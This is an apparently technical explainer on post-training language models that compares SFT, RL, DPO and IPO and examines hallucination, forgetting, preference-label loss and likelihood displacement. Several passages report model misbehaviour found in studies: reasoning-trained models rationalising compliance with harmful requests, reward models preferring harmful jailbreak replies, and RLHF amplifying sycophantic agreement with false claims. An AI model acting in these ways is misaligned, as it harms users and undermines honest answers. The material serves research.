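How many tokens errors affect depends heavily on whether the model can recover. If it never recovers, an average of 368 of the 1,000 tokens come at or after the first error. If it gets back on track within 20 tokens each time, errors affect only about 20 tokens. The 63% figure is therefore correct for a model that never recovers from its mistakes, but whether a real model behaves this way has to be tested.

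### Demonstrations that contain corrections

A demonstration can include a false start and its correction. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model learns from such text. The researchers had Qwen3-32B answer 20,480 maths problems with long reasoning followed by a tidy solution, and kept only responses with the right final answer. A second dataset had the same solutions without the reasoning. A third had long reasoning about Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-14B-Base, a smaller pretrained model, before and after SFT on each dataset.

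| Demonstrations | MATH500 (maths) | AIME24 (competition maths) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Maths, solution only | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Countdown, with reasoning | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| Maths, with reasoning | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |

Training on reasoning about a toy game, Countdown, helped more on all four tests than training on worked solutions to real maths problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model picked up general procedures such as backtracking and checking. That is plausible, but the reasoning was also far longer than the solutions, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the procedures from the effect of length. The effect also depended on the model. InternLM2.5-20B, which started from a lower level, rose only from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH500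 after the Countdown training.

The errors in these demonstrations are also Qwen3-32B's, and may differ from the ones the smaller model makes. Learning to reason at length made models less safe. After training, they more often used their reasoning to justify complying with harmful requests, for example by concluding that the purpose was educational. The loss of safety was much larger with the reasoning than without it.

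### Stating what the model does not know

Demonstrations can also contain facts the model doesn't know. If a demonstration answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", SFT makes that answer more probable whether or not the model has any basis for it. Several researchers have suspected that training on such unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make things up.

Testing the idea requires a way to tell which facts a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed one for *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, with ten different sets of example questions. Each time, they took the model's top answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the questions.

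They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on held-out questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and until then those facts did little harm. After 50 passes, it had learned them all. With a dataset of only unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the peak to 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts the model had reliably known before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. With a dataset of facts the model had sometimes got right, overall accuracy fell only from 43.6% to 43.2%, so the number of passes alone did not cause the larger drop.

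The damage extended to types of question that were absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to answer questions without knowing the answers. Later work supports this but also suggests a second mechanism. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models give unfamiliar questions the kind of response that such questions received in the training data. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which looks more like leakage than a habit of guessing.

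Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", in a dataset where half the facts were unknown. At its peak, the model trained on this data answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. The relabelled data therefore cut wrong answers from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but it also cut right answers from 43% to about 36%. Further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

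The experiment covered one model and short factual answers, and essays or explanations are harder to sort into known and unknown. The result also means that the value of a demonstration depends on the model being trained, because the same true sentence can teach one model to use facts it has already learned and another to make up answers.

### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

The best-known comparison of SFT and RL is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). One of its tasks is a card game in which the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. The other task is street navigation, which used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Further tests changed the images by using another card colour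 or other cities.

Chu and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL from a verifier, using equal computation.

| Test under changed conditions | Start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation as text, new directions (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
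| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL still required initial SFT. Without it, the model wrote long, rambling replies that gave the verifier nothing it could extract and reward, and every run failed. RL also failed to repair a model after too much SFT. Its advantage came partly from letting the model revise. Before trying again, the model saw the verifier's comments and its own earlier attempts, which ordinary demonstrations leave out. On the text version of the card game, RL with one attempt improved the score under changed rules by 0.48 points, while RL with ten attempts improved it by 5.99 points using the same amount of computation.

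A fall from 80.8% to 1.3% seems too steep to be a loss of skill, and *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler explanation for similar failures. Lin and colleagues trained models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. When a new prompt renamed Sokoban's four moves, for example as the numbers 1 to 4, a Qwen model trained only on answers solved none of the puzzles. When Lin and colleagues scored its replies to the same prompt by the old names, its success rate returned to 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore an instruction that never varied in training.

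The remedy was to choose random names for the moves in each demonstration. The Qwen model then solved 84% to 92% of the puzzles under unseen names. This didn't help with harder puzzles, and success on a larger grid with two boxes fell from 19% to 9%. Demonstrations with both varied names and written-out reasoning raised that to 40%, compared with 10% for RL. On the card game with the jack, queen and king counted as 11, 12 and 13, the same combination reached 89% and RL 80%. RL did better in one case, the five-card game with a Llama model, by 37% to 23%.

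The length of training can also make results misleading. After one pass through their maths data, Ren and colleagues also found weak results outside maths, and some scores fell. After eight passes, most of those scores had recovered and risen above their starting level. For the same number of training steps, repeating examples helped more than using a wider variety. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Poor demonstrations, however, did lasting harm. SFT on NuminaMath, a public collection of maths solutions, cut the coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%.

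In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noted that comparisons usually give SFT one response per problem but give RL many. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per problem did worse than RL. SFT came close when it used as many correct responses as RL had sampled (about 39,000), and it matched RL when it also used the wrong responses (about 138,000 responses in total).

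Some of the gap in the smaller runs may come from answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the RL model scored 45.7% and the model that imitated Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Guessing would do better than 1.1%, so the imitating model probably gave its answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise.

These results refute the idea that SFT can only memorise, but they don't make RL redundant, because much of the successful SFT data came from RL. Lin and colleagues took their reasoning demonstrations from a Qwen3-8B model after RL on the same puzzles. SFT on Hou and colleagues' best dataset beat RL, but 90% of the responses in that dataset came from the RL-trained version of the model. Imitation can pass on what RL has found, if the demonstrations cover enough of it. Hou and colleagues used another model to label the solution methods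 in their data and counted 138, most of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on new kinds of problem. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process images, also focuses on the training data and proposes filtering it to narrow the gap between SFT and RL.

### Forgetting old skills

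A model can lose existing skills when it is trained on a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used SFT and RL to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new and existing skills. As performance on the new task improved, the benchmark scores barely changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in the maths experiment.

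Shenfeld and colleagues tested several possible predictors of how much of its earlier ability a model loses in training, including changes in its parameters and in its internal activity. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in this loss in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

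The four-answer example shows why RL tends to change the model less than SFT does. The verifier accepts answers A and B, which start with a combined probability of 0.30. The closest policy that always passes keeps their original ratio, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is log(1/0.30), or 1.20. SFT on A alone also has to remove B, and because A starts at 0.10, the divergence is log(1/0.10), or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training ends at the closest policy that always passes. Ordinary gradient steps only approximate this, since in the earlier table they pushed B up twice as hard as A. In this example, staying close to the starting policy also preserves B's faulty working.

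If forgetting depends on distance, SFT on nearby demonstrations should cause little forgetting, and the results support this. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the closest set of correct labels, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the output of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off.

Lai and colleagues (2025) had offered another explanation, that RL forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task with four methods. GRPO forgot about as little as a variant that learned only from correct rollouts. SFT and SimPO, a preference method related to DPO that here used right and wrong answers from outside sources, both forgot more, by similar amounts. Where the responses came from therefore mattered more than whether they included wrong ones. The evidence comes from models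 of moderate size, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain why a larger shift on the new task damages old skills.

### Training on the model's own answers

The GRPO variant that learned only from correct rollouts is effectively SFT, since it trains the current model to imitate its own correct responses. Training on such responses collected only once, beforehand, is called rejection-sampled SFT. The demonstrations then start out in the model's own wording and are less likely to state facts it hasn't learned.

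Sampling only once loses much of the benefit. Wu and colleagues drew four responses to each of 100,000 maths questions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept about 140,000 correct ones. SFT on these raised the model's average over five benchmarks from 15.9% to 24.0%. GRPO, also with four responses per question, raised it to 32.0%, twice the gain. This fits the *DeepSeekMath* comparison, in which fresh samples came to work better as the model changed.

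Training only on correct answers also removes most of the evidence about mistakes. A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training data, and discarding a failed attempt also discards its good steps. Hou and colleagues found that wrong responses helped as demonstrations, which suggests that those steps have some value, though imitation can't separate them from the errors around them.

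Correcting the model's own attempts addresses this more directly. Yu and colleagues describe methods in which the model sees a reference answer and rewrites its solution. In another method, SPOT, a stronger model fixes a faulty solution with the smallest possible edits, and training then reinforces the corrected steps and penalises the errors. Training on corrections gives the model a demonstration at the point where it went wrong, but it requires a source of corrections, and the model may make different mistakes afterwards.

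### Reweighting the tokens

Wu and colleagues' dynamic fine-tuning multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token, which weakens the correction of a confident mistake. If the demonstration has "48" but the model expects "46" and gives "48" a probability of 0.05, the size of the gradient on the logit for "48" drops from 0.95 to 0.0475.

Dynamic fine-tuning still worked well on maths, scoring 35.4% when applied to the 140,000 verified responses, compared with 32.0% for GRPO. On code, ordinary SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on the HumanEval benchmark from 62.2% to 54.9%, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 67.7%. After training on maths, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", so part of the benefit may come from not forcing the model to copy incidental wording.

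Two details weaken the theoretical case for it. The derivation from reinforcement learning calls for weighting each response by its total probability, but when Wu and colleagues tried that, the average was 15.8%, no better than before training. Only the token-by-token version worked. Their main maths experiments also used demonstrations from NuminaMath, which did harm in tests by Ren and colleagues. Ignoring improbable tokens is sensible when many demonstrations are poor, so the results on NuminaMath are weaker evidence that it helps when demonstrations are good.

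Dynamic fine-tuning failed on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1%, while SFT raised it to 36.6%. Wu and colleagues explain that weighting by the model's confidence reinforces outputs it was already likely to produce.

Yu and colleagues point out that a low probability can mean either a hard step or a bad token. Some newer methods therefore also use entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. One of them, RankTuner, gives more weight to a demonstrated token when the model assigns it a low probability and concentrates its probability on other tokens. This happens when the model is about to write "46", but it would also happen if the model were right and the demonstration contained the error.

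## What is lost when a judgement is recorded as a choice between two answers?

Unlike a demonstration, a preference pair includes an answer marked as worse, but the mark shows only how that answer compares with the other one. In the baker's problem, a judge who prefers the clear solution A to the wrong answer C may think C is useless or only slightly careless, and the recorded pair is the same either way. The table lists five things a judge may know that a pair leaves out.

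| What the pair omits | Two situations that produce the same pair |
|---|---|
| How much better the preferred answer is | The rejected answer is wrong, or it has one typo |
| Why it is better | It is correct, or it is more polite |
| Whether both answers are bad | One answer is right, or both are wrong |
| Whether the judge was sure | The judge spotted an error, or guessed |
| Who would disagree | Everyone would choose the same answer, or 40% would choose the other |

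Developers sometimes know how much better one answer was rated than another but discard that information. Tülu 3, for example, kept only the order of GPT-4o's average ratings, so a pair with averages of 5 and 4.75 counts as much as one with 5 and 1.

No algorithm that receives only the pairs can recover what the label omits. The Bradley–Terry model loses more information because it gives each response a single score, and some patterns of preference don't fit any set of scores. A reward model fitted to the same pairs has both problems. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that DPO and RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model have the same ideal policy even when people's preferences violate the Bradley–Terry assumption, as long as the best-fitting scores are finite.

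A choice between two answers doesn't show whether both are bad, because any term shared by their rewards cancels out, as β log Z(x) did in the DPO derivation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with the decision to keep or replace an engine. The true reward for keeping it is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, but DPO's implicit rewards are 0.24 and 0.30, which reverses the order. The difference in reward between keeping and replacing is still exactly right at each mileage, so the policy chooses well.

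The omission does more harm when the good answer is missing from the comparison. If a judge compares two answers to the baker's problem, 16 and 17, and picks 17 because it is closer, DPO raises the score of 17, although the pair contains no evidence that 18 would beat both.

### What a 60% majority becomes

Suppose 60% of labels favour answer X over answer Y. The Bradley–Terry model then needs a score gap that satisfies σ(gap) = 0.6, which is

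$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$$

This gap can arise when everyone is nearly indifferent and picks X 60% of the time, or when 60% of people firmly prefer X and 40% firmly prefer Y. In the second case, Y could be better on average if the minority cares more about the choice.

The ideal DPO policy multiplies the starting odds of X over Y by e^(gap/β). If p is the share of labels that favour X, then

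$$\frac{\pi^*(X)}{\pi^*(Y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(X)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. If X and Y start out equally likely, X ends up with odds of 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%. The table gives the probability of X for other values.

| Labels that favour X | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
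| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.99% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the vote, and smaller values exaggerate the majority's lead. The choice of β therefore also determines how often the model gives the minority's preferred answer. These figures show the direction of training and are not a forecast, because a real training run may stop well short of the ideal policy.

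### Averaging over people the model cannot see

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the judge is, what instructions they followed and what mood they were in. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a grant for low-income students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority and badly harms the students who need it.

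Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant and 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning it gains the average user 1.2 units, but 80% of the labels favor the answer that omits it. If the model starts out equally likely to mention or omit the grant, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy omits it with odds of about a million to one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their Borda count, a measure from an eighteenth-century voting rule. The Borda count of a response a is the average probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to another response:

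$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where 𝒜 is the set of responses and p(a, b) is the share of judgements that favour a over b. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly from all pairs, and a separate score for every response.

Under this rule, the result depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60% of people still prefer X to Y, but the data now includes Z, a clumsier paraphrase of Y that everyone ranks just below Y. X wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its average is 60%. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, so its average is 70%. The fitted scores now put Y above X, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Language models produce many near-duplicates, so this could easily happen. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describes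 a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but a developer still has to define "close".

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, the scores still rank responses by their average value to people. They also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, however many it has.

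The researchers tested the effect on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of its pairs, judges chose the more helpful response, and for the other half they chose the more harmless one. The researchers fitted one reward model to each half and one to the combined data, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into a harmful reply. The model fitted to the helpfulness half scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, and the model fitted to the harmlessness half did so for 3.7%. The combined labels didn't show whether judges had chosen for helpfulness or harmlessness, and the model fitted to them scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of the prompts.

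### When everyone seems to agree

When 60% of labels favour X, the Bradley–Terry model fits them with a finite score gap between X and Y. If every label favours X, widening the gap always improves the fit, so the best gap is infinite. Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal policy then gives Y a probability of zero whatever the value of β, which means the KL penalty has no effect on the end result.

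A small sample can easily show complete agreement even when people disagree. If 80% of people would prefer X, a single label records 100% support for one side, and five labels have a 33% chance of all favouring X. Azar and colleagues trained a policy with DPO on three possible answers, comparing each pair once. One answer won both of its comparisons, and after 18,000 steps the policy put all its probability on that answer at every β they tried.

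A separate reward model may provide some protection. By their account, reward models in practice fit such data imperfectly, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty remains effective. DPO loses this unintended protection, though stopping training early can replace it.

Their own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the unlimited gap with a target. Let h be the change in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one since the reference model:

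$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The loss rises again if h exceeds 1/(2β). When everyone prefers X and the starting odds are even, X reaches a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO pushes it towards 100% in both cases. In the 60/40 example with β = 0.1, the target for h is +5 for six labels in ten and −5 for the other four. The loss is lowest at the average of these targets, h = 1, which gives X odds of 2.7 to 1, or 73%, compared with 98% under DPO.

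IPO still can't distinguish an indifferent population from a divided one, because both produce the same labels. It maximises a response's average win rate against a fixed set of alternatives, which is a kind of Borda count, so it mainly changes how strongly each label affects the model, not how the labels are combined. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can meet IPO's target exactly and still rank a pair wrongly, because the target can be too small. For example, if the reference model makes the rejected answer 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one, meeting the target at β = 0.1 still leaves it 148 times as likely. Azar and colleagues tested IPO on a handful of abstract actions, so their results confirm the mathematics but don't show how much IPO helps a language model.

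### Ties, cycles and models that are too simple

The basic DPO format cannot record a tie. If a developer drops tied pairs, the judgement is lost. If the judge is forced to pick, the model is pushed towards one of two equally good answers. A developer can also count a tie as half a vote for each answer. The DPO loss is then lowest when the two implicit rewards are equal, so the tie trains the model to keep the reference model's odds between the two answers. Even then, the tie doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

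Preferences can also run in a circle. If three judges rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, so they predict an even split for every pair, and changing the language model would not lower the DPO loss. Here the pairwise choices record the circle, but giving each answer a single score discards it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that one person's choices can also form a circle when a different quality decides each comparison.

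Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies, instead of relying on a single score, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the three-way circle, without a KL penalty, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare among methods that use only anonymous comparisons of this kind. It is still limited to the comparisons the developer collected.

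DPO can go wrong even when the Bradley–Terry model is true and the data is unlimited. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, trace this to the language model's limited flexibility. Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, all equally likely at the start. The model has only one adjustable number, and changing it makes either the first answer more likely and the second less likely, or the reverse. Most of the comparisons are between the first and third answers, so DPO fits those by making the first answer more likely. The second answer, which has the highest reward, then becomes less likely, and the average reward falls. Reinforcement learning with the correct rewards would move the number in the other direction and make the second answer more likely.

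A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so it can't set every response's probability independently. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds adjustable variables to the DPO loss, and report that it consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. Reward models have a related weakness. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can score the answer every judge prefers below the alternative, because fitting other comparisons better can outweigh getting the unanimous one right.

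### How length and agreement get into the signal

A pair doesn't record why a judge chose an answer, so training can reinforce any feature that preferred answers tend to share. Judges may hardly notice that they prefer longer answers, but if they choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the earlier table gives the longer one an ideal probability of 88% at β = 0.1.

Reward model scores correlate moderately with response length. *PIKA* (2025), a project on synthetic training data, used a reward model to score five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The preferred responses averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. The longest of the five scored highest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found similar correlations, 0.37 and 0.27, for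 two other reward models on a standard test. These figures don't prove a bias towards length, because a longer answer may be more complete.

Penalising length can cause new problems, such as overconfidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a preference-based reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. The average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that the reward model wrongly treats the result as confidence.

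Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with someone when they are wrong, is a more worrying case. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used features of the responses to predict human choices in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model's. A match with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features.

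*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a small amount of optimisation increases a model's agreement with false beliefs if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. The change is also proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the model's initial chance of agreeing. It is therefore largest when the model initially agrees with a given false claim about half the time, and very small when the model almost never agrees.

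Results from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) suggest that human judges are less to blame than this account implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they used a language model to grade how much responses in three datasets agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

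| Dataset and judges | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

When the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair differed in agreeableness, judges chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, close to the 60/40 split above. Much of that preference is justified, since agreeing with a true claim is correct. But the pair doesn't record whether the claim was true, so a model could learn to agree in general. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to justify because the moral claims were invalid. The contrast with Community Alignment suggests that the size of the problem depends on who the judges are and what the developer asks them to do.

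### What richer labels restore

A rating or a label such as "slightly better" records how strong a preference is, and separate ratings can also show that both answers are bad. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) tries to use ratings within DPO. But one judge's 4 may be another's 5, and a developer who averages their ratings is treating the two scales as comparable. The Pell Grant case requires the same decision, because the answer depends on whether one student's large gain outweighs several others' mild annoyance.

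Asking several people about each pair shows how their votes split. If the developer then keeps only the majority's choice, a 60/40 split is recorded as if it were unanimous, and the problem that Azar and colleagues described returns. Discarding the minority's votes also changes the voting rule, so that answers are ranked by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example with the paraphrase, X wins both of its contests and returns to first place.

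The vote share alone still doesn't distinguish indifference from division. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of statistical methods can't reliably estimate how much people differ without information about who gave each label. Asking each person the same question twice would help. A person's two independent choices would match 52% of the time in the indifferent population, where everyone picks X 60% of the time, and always in the firmly divided one. Halpern and colleagues report more generally that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of judge. The developer still has to decide which people to ask and how much each type should count.

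Explicit criteria record why an answer is better. A developer who keeps separate the helpfulness and harmlessness labels of HH-RLHF can fit two scores and choose how to combine them. But someone has to write the criteria and set the weights, and the criteria can bring back the bias they were meant to remove. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading rubrics, then trained a small Llama model on the grades. Training with rubrics that emphasised these values led to inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than training with rubrics that played them down.

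Another approach is to model the disagreement itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They then ranked responses by the low end of the range, which penalises answers that some judges would strongly dislike. On the combined HH-RLHF data, one version cut the preference for harmful replies to jailbreaks from the ordinary reward model's 25.1% to 13.4%, but also reduced accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. Under this ranking, strong objections from some judges can outweigh approval from the rest, which suits dangerous requests better than controversial but useful answers.

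Developers can also fit a separate reward model to each group of judges, then offer several answers or choose the one that best fits the user. This keeps a minority's preferences from being averaged away, but the developer has to draw the boundaries between groups. Closer matching can also make a model too agreeable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, without further training, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

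## Why can DPO make the preferred answer less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. Suppose training has changed the log-probability of the preferred answer by +1 and that of the rejected answer by −2. The difference is 3, and at β = 0.1 the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(0.1\times 3)\approx 0.554$$

Log-probability changes of −2 for the preferred answer and −5 for the rejected one also differ by 3, so they give the same loss. A change of +1 makes the preferred answer 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, while a change of −2 makes it about a seventh as likely. The loss falls from its starting value of 0.693 in both cases, and it doesn't favour the one in which the preferred answer becomes more likely.

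A short preferred answer may also be so likely already that its probability can't rise much. If it starts at 0.8, its log-probability can increase by at most 0.22, while the rejected answer's can fall without limit. Halving the rejected answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the gap between the two log-probabilities by 0.69. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns that the rejected answer can dominate the optimisation for a similar reason.

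### Where the lost probability goes

If both answers lose probability, other responses must gain it. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) tracked this shift in Pythia-410M, a small open model, during DPO on HH-RLHF. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.9 and that of rejected ones by 26.35, so the gap widened as intended. Unrelated responses fell even more, by 27.55. The log-probability of the model's own most probable outputs rose by 5.85, so probability became more concentrated on responses that were already likely.

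Probability can also shift to an answer with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. These figures are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs, so a model may recover later.

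### Why shared parameters matter

The four-answer example with separate scores cannot produce this effect. After one small DPO step there, the log-probability of the preferred answer changes in proportion to

$$1-\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

which is never negative. For A over C it is 1 − 0.10 + 0.60 = 1.50, so A gains.

A language model condenses the text so far into a hidden embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Each token has its own list, and the model computes the token's logit by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Changing the hidden embedding to adjust the score of one answer therefore changes many other logits too.

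The consequence appears even in a model whose embedding is a single number, h. Suppose raising h by 1 changes the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +1, −1 and −2. Training the model with DPO to prefer "No" over "Never" raises h, because a higher h widens the gap between their logits.

| Increase in h | Yes | No | Never | Odds of No over Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 |
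| 1 | 47% | 51% | 2% | 22 to 1 |
| 2 | 87% | 13% | 0.2% | 59 to 1 |

The DPO loss improves with every row, although the model ends up saying "Yes".

The general condition comes from the gradients of the two log-probabilities, g_w for the preferred response and g_l for the rejected one. Under small steps, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$$

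The first term is the effect of raising the preferred response's probability. The inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ measures how much pushing down the rejected response also lowers the preferred one. In the top row of the table, the first term is 0.01 and the inner product is 0.11, so the probability of "No" falls from the start. A near-certain token has a small gradient, which helps explain why DPO can easily lower the probability of an answer that SFT has already made very likely.

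Mouiche and Bahi call the concentration on already probable outputs "squeezing", a term from Ren and Sutherland, who suggested in 2024 that it causes displacement. Razin and colleagues object that squeezing alone is not enough. They proved that in Ren and Sutherland's simplified model, which has a fixed hidden embedding and one-token answers, the upward push on the preferred answer always outweighs squeezing, so displacement also requires the hidden embedding to change.

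### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how strongly a pair should cause displacement, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

H_w is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings at each position of the preferred response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected response. The formula resembles the condition above with its sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall. The derivation assumes training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it sets a group of coefficients, mostly positive in practice, to 1.

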